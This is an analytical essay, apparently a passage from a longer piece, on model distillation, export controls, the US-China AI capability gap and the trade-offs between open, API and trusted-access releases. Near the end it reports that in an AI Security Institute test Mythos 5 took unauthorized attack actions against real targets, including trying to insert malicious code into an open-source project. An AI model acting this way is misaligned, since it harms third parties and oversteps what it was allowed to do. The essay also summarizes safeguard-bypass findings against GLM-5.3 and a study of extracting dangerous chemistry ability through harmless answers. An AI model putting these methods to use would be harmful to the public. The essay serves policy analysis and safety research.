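| BLADE Act (Senate) | Address extraction of closed models by foreign companies | Introduced, August |

The first of these, as introduced in the U.S. House, would give the secretary of state 180 days to determine which foreign entities had distilled American closed models and which had sold them accounts. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress within 210 days and update them annually for three years. The bill exempts services that only help people in the listed countries reach the open internet. In June, The Next Web considered it uncertain whether the final defense bill would include either the House bill or the amendment planned by Senators Bill Hagerty and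 Andy Kim.

The US government can sanction foreign companies or put them on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The Center for Data Innovation doubts that this would deter distillation much. A listing could hurt a company that needs American chips, but one that trains on smuggled or rented hardware has already found ways around such rules. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies on June 8 over alleged military ties, not distillation. Alibaba sued to get off the list.

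Toner advised Congress against measures aimed only at distillation because they could hurt American companies or distract from threats such as weight theft. Talks with China have produced little so far. Anthropic published a paper on distillation during President Trump's visit in May, and the July meeting in Chengdu ended without concrete commitments.

### The June restriction on Claude

In June 2026, the US government used export controls on a closed model, but against its American developer, Anthropic. A Commerce Department order barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, and Anthropic complied by turning both off for everyone.

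The department told Anthropic in a letter that it was using its power to control technology that officials believe could reach a foreign military or spy agency, according to a copy described in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). The department gave no public explanation. Anthropic believed the trigger was a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. The administration had earlier considered controls when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, but held off after Anthropic withdrew that access.

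Four House members from both parties asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick what risk he saw and whether other companies' models could face the same restrictions. The department completed a national security review and lifted the restrictions at the end of June, roughly two to three weeks after imposing them.

### Do export controls reach an API?

Ordinary export controls cover things that leave the country, such as chips, software or model weights. When someone in Beijing sends Claude a question, the answer leaves the country but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration: "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model".

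The June order shows that the government may nonetheless restrict access to a particular hosted model by sending its provider a letter. The provider must then keep out foreign users, including those who lie about who they are, but an ordinary distiller's query doesn't become an illegal export. Turning the model off for everyone would keep out all foreign users, but the provider could then no longer sell access to it.

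The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, would extend export controls to foreign use of American technology through the cloud when that use could seriously threaten national security. It applies most naturally to rented chips, some of which the Commerce Department's November rule already covers. The act would probably cover questions sent to Claude only if the government treated the hosted model as a controlled item. The rescinded 2025 rule on closed weights might have provided a basis for treating it that way.

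## Reaching the same ability without the rival's outputs

The fifth premise is that rivals wouldn't reach the same ability as fast through their own research. The best-documented test of this is the spread of reasoning models after September 2024.

### What a rival learns from a launch

An existence proof is a public demonstration that something can be done. In AI it is usually a product or a test score, and rivals learn from it where to focus their effort even if the developer publishes no method.

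Suppose a laboratory thinks a certain kind of training has a 10 percent chance of working. Trying it would cost $50 million, and success would be worth $200 million. The expected return is $20 million, less than the cost, so the laboratory doesn't try. Then a competitor sells a model that plainly depends on such training. If the laboratory now puts the chance at 80 percent, the expected return rises to $160 million and the attempt is worth making. The figures are invented, but the example shows how a launch can change a rival's plans before the rival has collected any of the model's outputs.

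When OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, it left out the method but reported that the model kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. API-only access can't keep this kind of information from rivals, because a developer has to show what a model can do to sell it.

### The models that followed o1

Several companies released reasoning models within six months. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

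| Model | Developer | Released | Days after o1-preview | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 28, 2024 | 77 | Weights, little about training |
| R1 and R1-Zero | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 130 | Weights and method |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | January 2025 | about 130 | Method |
| Grok-3 mini | xAI | February 19, 2025 | 160 | Little about training |
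| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 165 | Little about training |

DeepSeek released R1 a month before Anthropic released its first reasoning model. Its quickness owed something to earlier work. It trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method it had published in early 2024, before o1 existed. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ for being correct and in the required format. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

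$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely, without using a teacher model at any step. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

DeepSeek first reported that R1-Zero scored 71.0 percent on AIME, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes as comparable to the September version of o1. The later Nature paper gave 77.9 percent. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek produced R1 through fine-tuning on example traces and more RL.

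Moonshot's report on Kimi k1.5 describes a similar recipe of fine-tuning on a small set of example traces, then RL on long reasoning. Neither company used tree search, in which software explores many possible next steps and keeps the promising ones. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on it.

A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University made this guess. In the first part of its attempt to reproduce o1, it generated training data by tree search and had GPT-4 refine some of the steps. For the second part, *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), it switched to distillation, apparently in the same November paper that Reuters later described. A student trained on reasoning built from o1-mini's answers and summaries beat o1-preview on AIME. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that o1-mini also beats o1-preview on that test, so the student had not necessarily surpassed o1-mini, its teacher.

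The Shanghai team finished 71 days after o1's release, and DeepSeek released R1 after 130. The difference of about two months is a rough estimate of the time distillation saved, and it could easily be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the Shanghai model was strong at competition mathematics, while R1 was a general product that might have taken longer to match through distillation. It may be too low for other laboratories, few of which could have matched DeepSeek's 130 days, since DeepSeek started with its own RL method and a very strong base model.

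The Shanghai team warned against relying too heavily on its own shortcut and argued that training researchers to think from first principles mattered more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a similar warning about commercial competition. A laboratory with little computing power can invent better methods, replicate a leader's innovations or train on a leader's outputs, but only the first gives it a chance of overtaking the leader.

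### Why the two routes look alike from outside

Labs that copied o1's answers and labs that reproduced its training both ended up with models that write long traces, check their work and score well on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1-Zero began to reconsider its earlier steps during RL, using phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". A distilled student picks up the same phrases by imitation, so it isn't possible to tell from them where a model learned them.

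To confirm that a model was trained without a rival's outputs, outsiders would have to see its training data, and even the most open accounts are incomplete. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes R1-Zero's reasoning data as coming from unknown sources. The best evidence that reinforcement learning works without leaked reasoning traces is DeepSeek's experiment on a Qwen model older than o1, but the gain there was much smaller than R1-Zero's.

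Many laboratories probably use both routes at once. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (beren, 2026) draws on experience at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils. In that account, distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and the large gains come from RL on tasks with checkable answers. A model trained this way is partly a copy and partly its developer's own work, and no test on the finished weights can yet measure the share of each.

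Abilities can also spread between Chinese laboratories. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem repeats the claim that DeepSeek supplies a strong open base model and other Chinese laboratories close the remaining gap through post-training. This is hearsay, though it is feasible because DeepSeek's weights are openly released. If it is true, the other laboratories would also inherit anything DeepSeek had gained by distillation.

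### The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The usual evidence for how fast Chinese developers are catching up is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. It treats each benchmark like an exam question. If a model has capability $C$, its expected score on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}_b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C - D_b)}}$$

where $D_b$ is the capability needed to score 50 percent and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch fits all the $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ values together, so it can compare models that took different tests.

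The table gives the scores of leading American and Chinese models. SCSP read the scores in the first three rows from a chart, the fourth row comes from Epoch AI's data, and the last is a later comparison by SCSP.

| Date | American | Chinese | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | | | about 26 |
| January 2025 | about 142 | about 139 (R1) | about 3 |
| November 2025 | | | about 9 |
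| June 2026 | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 153.2 (Qwen3.7-Max) | 8.1 |
| After July 2026 | 163 (Claude Fable 5) | 158 (Kimi K3) | 5 |

Epoch revises its scores as results come in, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little. The last row also leaves out American models released since the summer.

Epoch measures the gap by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and counting the months since the best American model was no better. Between 2023 and the end of 2025 the gap averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3, using a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, which is lower than the 158 SCSP reports.

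The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. Using another popular index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 put the same model only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to publish implied about two. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on public mathematics tests, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent.

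The gap narrowed by about 23 points between September 2023 and January 2025. The American agencies date the distillation campaigns to late 2024 at the earliest, so most of that narrowing came before the activity they describe. During 2025, when they say the campaigns were under way, the gap widened again. This doesn't rule out an effect from distillation, because the American frontier was also speeding up, and the Chinese models might have fallen further behind without distilled data. SCSP cautions that benchmark data can't separate homegrown progress from distilled gains.

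scaling01 noticed that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and wondered whether this marked the start of large-scale distillation. But followers may simply improve faster because the leaders have shown them the direction. They may also have trained hard for well-known benchmarks. The comparison used the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories, which makes luck another candidate.

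Uneven ability may be better evidence of distillation than average ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weakness at hacking tasks as support for the distillation allegations. A student model would be weak where its teacher refused to answer, and Anthropic's Fable 5 blocks many hacking requests. But a laboratory that did its own research and gave little attention to hacking would have the same weakness.

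### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek's training cost is often cited as proof that a rival can catch up cheaply, or that it must have cheated. The figure belongs to V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 counted 2.788 million hours of use on Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

$$2{,}788{,}000 \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000$$

Training took about 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used, and pretraining accounted for roughly 96 percent of the hours. DeepSeek later reported that training R1 cost an additional $294,000.

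These sums leave out salaries, chip purchases, data, and all the experiments DeepSeek used to choose its final run. They also leave out what other companies spent finding out that long reasoning trained by RL works. So they can't be compared with an American company's whole research budget. They do show that the training itself may be cheap once a laboratory knows what to train.

Epoch estimates that R1 took about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4 nearly two years earlier, yet R1 scores about 14 points higher on the ECI. Better algorithms and data probably explain most of that gain, as they do for American models over the same period. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* gives a later example. Moonshot credits changes in architecture and training for K3's 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, and one of those changes grew out of published research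 from late 2024.

### How many months would perfect protection have bought?

If no Chinese developer had ever trained on an American model's answers, how much further behind would the best Chinese model be? Nobody seems to have published an estimate in months. A simple model at least shows what the answer depends on. Suppose Chinese developers would otherwise keep pace with the American frontier, and distillation supplies a share $s$ of their progress. If it stops and they find no substitute, then after $t$ months they have fallen behind by an extra

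$$s \times t \text{ months}$$

Over a year, a 10 percent share delays them by about five weeks and a 50 percent share by six months. The delay keeps growing for as long as the protection lasts.

Estimates of distillation's contribution vary widely. Interconnects put the gap after Kimi K3 at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine, and judged that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* argues that distillation clearly explains some of K3's ability but nowhere near all of it, since K3's preliminary ECI score falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend. The US official who spoke to Reuters called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed.

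Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may together leave Chinese models up to nine months behind in the coming months. A nine-month gap would be four to six months wider than Interconnects' figure of three to five months, and one month wider than CAISI's figure of eight.

The main argument for a low number is that rivals have other ways to reach the same ability. They can learn from launches and published papers, and DeepSeek has shown them how to train by RL without a teacher. Beren says China has plenty of experts who could write training data as good as what Western companies buy, and suspects that laboratories there distil mainly because models are cheaper and less trouble than people. If so, better protection would raise their costs more than it delayed them.

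A higher estimate of distillation's contribution is plausible for abilities unlike o1's. A program can check the answers to AIME problems, which made R1-Zero possible. Long programming projects, legal work and research often don't have answers that can be checked this way, and a laboratory without a capable grader can't easily run RL on them. Distillation also matters more to a laboratory short of chips, because good examples spare it some of the trial and error, and even a small gain can spread if the laboratory publishes its weights. I trust the low estimates more for mathematics and short programs, and much less for long agentic work, which the reported campaigns mostly targeted.

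The share of Chinese capability that comes from distillation would matter most if American companies agreed to slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful question is what the gap would look like then. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic computing power, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips and purchased training environments as well as distillation. They focus on distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is relatively easy to fix. A rival that depended on the outputs of American models would catch up with them and then struggle to go further, while one that depended on its own research could pass them.

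## What withholding the weights still restricts

The first to gain a model's ability through distillation is whoever trains on its answers, usually a laboratory with a strong base model and plenty of chips. A lone criminal seldom has either, and normally gains the ability only if the laboratory publishes its student model's weights. Most of a provider's controls therefore stop working against the laboratory before they stop working against the criminal, and some don't fail at all.

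### Watching, banning and switching off

A provider that hosts its own model can search its records for misuse. In September Anthropic described a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio was using. If the studio had run a downloaded model, no provider would have seen the instructions or the conversations.

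According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping 30 days of customer data for its most capable models, because the individual requests in a hacking campaign or weapons research can look harmless. This will somewhat reduce privacy for customers who had chosen to have nothing stored.

A laboratory escapes this monitoring once it has trained a student, because the teacher's provider never sees what anyone does with the student. Criminals escape it only if they can get a good enough model elsewhere. The hackers in the September report were still using Claude, some through stolen keys, even though they could have downloaded an open-weight model. That suggests open models weren't yet good or convenient enough for them, but Anthropic would not have seen any criminals who had already switched.

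Bans work less well than monitoring. One criminal group kept attacking new targets for about three weeks with an API key stolen from an earlier victim. Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that affected about 50,000 contractors. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped them from logging what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched its stored transcripts, which the publisher of an open-weight model would not have had, and found no worrying misuse.

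A provider can also cut off access, as Anthropic did within 90 minutes of learning that contractors had a key to Mythos Preview. But it can't recall answers that someone has already collected, and thezvi thought distillation was by far the most likely harm from that leak. Collecting 10,000 transcripts over the two weeks the key worked would have meant about 700 a day, which is easy with software. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

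Developers can also fix a hosted model more easily after release. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed its API to block a common way of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, starting with new accounts. Z.AI can improve the safeguards in its next open-weight model, but not in copies of the last one that people have already downloaded.

### Safeguards in published and distilled models

In August 2026, Z.AI said its GLM-5.3 model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.AI would offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. A company can enforce that rule on its own servers, but it can do little about misuse once people run the model on their own computers.

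*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the published model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.AI, but the US government's tests of the previous version, GLM-5.2, point the same way. CAISI, which ran those tests, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. It added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

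Neither test shows that distillation caused the weakness, which could also come from how much safety training Z.AI chose to give its models. The Frontier Model Forum says that distilled models keep strong coding skills but learn little, if any, of the teacher's safety training, though it offers no measurements. Penligent, a security company, describes a July 2026 test in which CTGT used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The student got better at finance but did not measurably pick up the teacher's tendency to answer sensitive questions selectively. The students of 2023, which were trained on all kinds of conversation, did pick up some of ChatGPT's caution.

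A laboratory that wants a cautious student model can add its own safety training. If it then publishes the weights, an individual who wants to misuse the model can remove that training, as with any other open-weight model.

### Refusing a whole subject

A distiller can't train on answers that a provider refuses to give. By Anthropic's account, this is why Z.AI gave up collecting hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model. Weeks later Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which CAISI found to be the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Fable's filters protected its answers but didn't keep Z.AI from acquiring the skill. They would have done more if every comparable model had used them.

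Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be a better example of refusals working. The White House says Moonshot distilled it from Fable, which Moonshot denies. When CAISI (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute tested its hacking ability in July, it scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. But Moonshot may simply have given hacking little attention.

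Refusals protect much less if Anthropic is right that a student model can gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking from exchanges that hardly touch those subjects. The company says this happens because distillation captures general reasoning, which improves nearly everything a model does. It published no figures, student models or test results to support this claim.

The nearest published test is *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, whose authors include Anthropic staff, so it isn't independent. It measured how well open models could answer eight questions about chemical weapons after training on a closed model's harmless chemistry answers. The open models had already had their refusals removed, so the test is about knowledge and skill. If $m$ is a model's score, the share of the gap that the student closed is

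$$\frac{m_{\text{student}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{teacher}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

where the base is the student before training and the teacher is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed. A student that rises from 2 to 3 when the teacher scores 5 has closed a third of the gap. The results below are for a 70-billion-weight Llama model.

| What the student trained on | Share of the gap closed, in percent |
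|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about chemical weapons | 50.9 |
| Its harmless answers from a closely related field | 33.7 |
| Its harmless answers about biology | 16.9 |
| Harmless related answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus | 71.1 |

With perfect refusals, the student would have gained a third less (second row versus first). The newer model's harmless answers helped the student more than the older model's dangerous ones, so an unchanged refusal policy protects less with each new model. Students trained on a similar amount of text from public textbooks gained little or nothing, which suggests that the closed model supplied something hard to find elsewhere.

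The biology result only partly supports Anthropic's claim, because harmless answers transfer dangerous ability but the effect shrinks quickly as their subject gets further from the dangerous one. Long agentic sessions might transfer more general skill than chemistry answers do. Another AI model produced the scores by comparing written answers, and it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. Nobody tested whether a person could use the answers in practice.

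The experiment is also an exception to the rule that only laboratories distil. The main training set had fewer than 10 million tokens, which would cost about $240 at the $25 per million tokens assumed earlier, so a skilled individual could afford the data. The resulting 70-billion-weight model would still be far weaker than the newest closed ones.

The researchers also tried an experimental version of Claude with much stricter filters, which refused 99.92 percent of their harmless questions, including very basic ones. Harmless questions of another kind still got through, and the student model gained about as much from those answers as from an unguarded model's. To block those questions too, a provider would have to refuse a lot of ordinary science.

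Another approach is to remove the knowledge from the public model so that distillation can't extract it. Filtering it out of the pretraining data works, but a developer that also wants a version with the knowledge for vetted laboratories has to train a second model. Anthropic has shown that training can confine such knowledge to a removable part of the weights, and is looking for ways to avoid the cost of a second training run.

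### Choosing which model to offer

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. This is good evidence that distillers target models they can get accounts for, but the Mythos 5 result is less impressive because Fable 5 has the same weights. A distiller could extract most of Mythos 5's knowledge from Fable 5, missing mainly the subjects that Fable 5's filters block.

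Mythos Preview is a cleaner case because the public had no comparable Claude model until Fable's release in June. At least some of its hacking ability still spread. The table compares its successor, Mythos 5, with GLM-5.3 on tests reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
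| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attacks built in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

Fasano and colleagues found that an open model with strong exploit-building skills appeared five months after Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a slightly longer lag by measuring how long ago the best closed models scored what GLM-5.3 scores now. By comparison, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6 about four months after Anthropic released that model to the public. Based on these dates, restricting Mythos delayed comparable open models by at most a few months more than an ordinary public release would have. Z.AI apparently reached this level of skill without using Mythos, relying on weaker models and its own training.

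But Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing used those few months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

Restricting access works only while the developer keeps the weights safe. Because Fable and Mythos share weights, anyone who stole Fable's would have Mythos without the filters. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to the weights. According to rud.is, the company designed its protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not the most capable governments or sophisticated insiders, and it says no frontier developer meets that higher standard. It also expects theft to become more tempting as distillation becomes harder. That could push a well-funded rival toward stealing the weights, which a lone misuser is much less able to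 do.

The table compares the three main ways of releasing a model.

| Release | What leaks | How fast | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The whole model, with removable safeguards | On the day of release | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Public API | Whatever a student can learn from the answers the provider allows | Weeks to collect, then months of training | Well-funded laboratories first, then everyone if they publish the student |
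| Trusted users only | Little, unless someone steals access or weights, but rivals still learn what is possible | No known distillation, though an open model had similar hacking skills in about five months | Vetted users, and anyone who takes their credentials |

### What trusted access costs

Restricting access means fewer people benefit. A hospital or volunteer software project outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to check its own code, while anyone can now use GLM-5.3 for that. Z.AI says its model has already helped document 2,436 vulnerabilities. Anthropic thinks this loss is unavoidable in biology. It described researchers working on compounds that could become either medicines or poisons, and concluded that no filter can reliably distinguish between the two intentions. It now regards programs for trusted users as the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities.

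Outsiders also find it harder to check a model they can't use. The AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with their normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs, a model attacked real targets without authorization. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its August risk report. The testers had access because Anthropic invited them, and a developer that chooses its testers can also refuse outside testing.

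Fable 5 had a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic launched it with new safeguards that users couldn't see operating. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) discussed them the day after the release, and Anthropic soon made them visible. Critics could respond that quickly because they had access to the model.

Trusted access also gives a few companies much power over who gets the best tools. Anthropic keeps its unreleased Model 2 for itself. On a test built from the company's past research problems, Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, so Anthropic's researchers have better help than researchers elsewhere. In its risk report, Anthropic warns that an authoritarian government could turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, but thezvi notes that the company's planned safety measures do nothing about concentrated power. The June export order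 showed that a government can also decide who may use a model.

Open weights avoid these problems, and some people prefer them for that reason despite the risks. A public API is a compromise, because outsiders can study the model's behavior but the developer can still change the terms or close outsiders' accounts.

### Resilience or restriction

Some people think society should focus on withstanding powerful models, since restricting them only delays their spread. In October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, defended this view as it applies to hacking. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes an earlier post arguing that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends. As evidence, the post cited GLM-5.3, which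 had been available for over a month with little public sign of serious harm.

Lambert also thinks people overestimate what an exploit can do on its own. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page, and Firefox's developers could fix the flaw it uses. In Lambert's view, open models also help keep attackers and defenders in balance, since both can use them.

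"Black October", as people called it, then brought a run of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the code-hosting platform GitLab. Lambert still largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it". The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the people who respond to attacks were overstretched. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system was working, though an opponent could say it was close to its limit.

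Opponents think the harm could happen faster than the repairs. Fasano and colleagues say GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that defenders benefit too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with such skills three days after Z.AI's announcement. CNAS worries more about the Chinese state than about lone criminals. It argues that models with Mythos-like skills would help groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has established a presence in American infrastructure, break in faster and on a larger scale.

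The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly defenders can use a new ability, which depends on the field. Software companies can often send a fix to millions of computers within days, so a few months of restricted access may let them close the worst holes. Defenses against a new pathogen take much longer to build and must be physically delivered. Resilience is therefore a more convincing substitute for restriction in hacking than in biology. Even in hacking, building resilience takes time, and Project Glasswing gave defenders that time by letting them use Mythos Preview while keeping it from the public.
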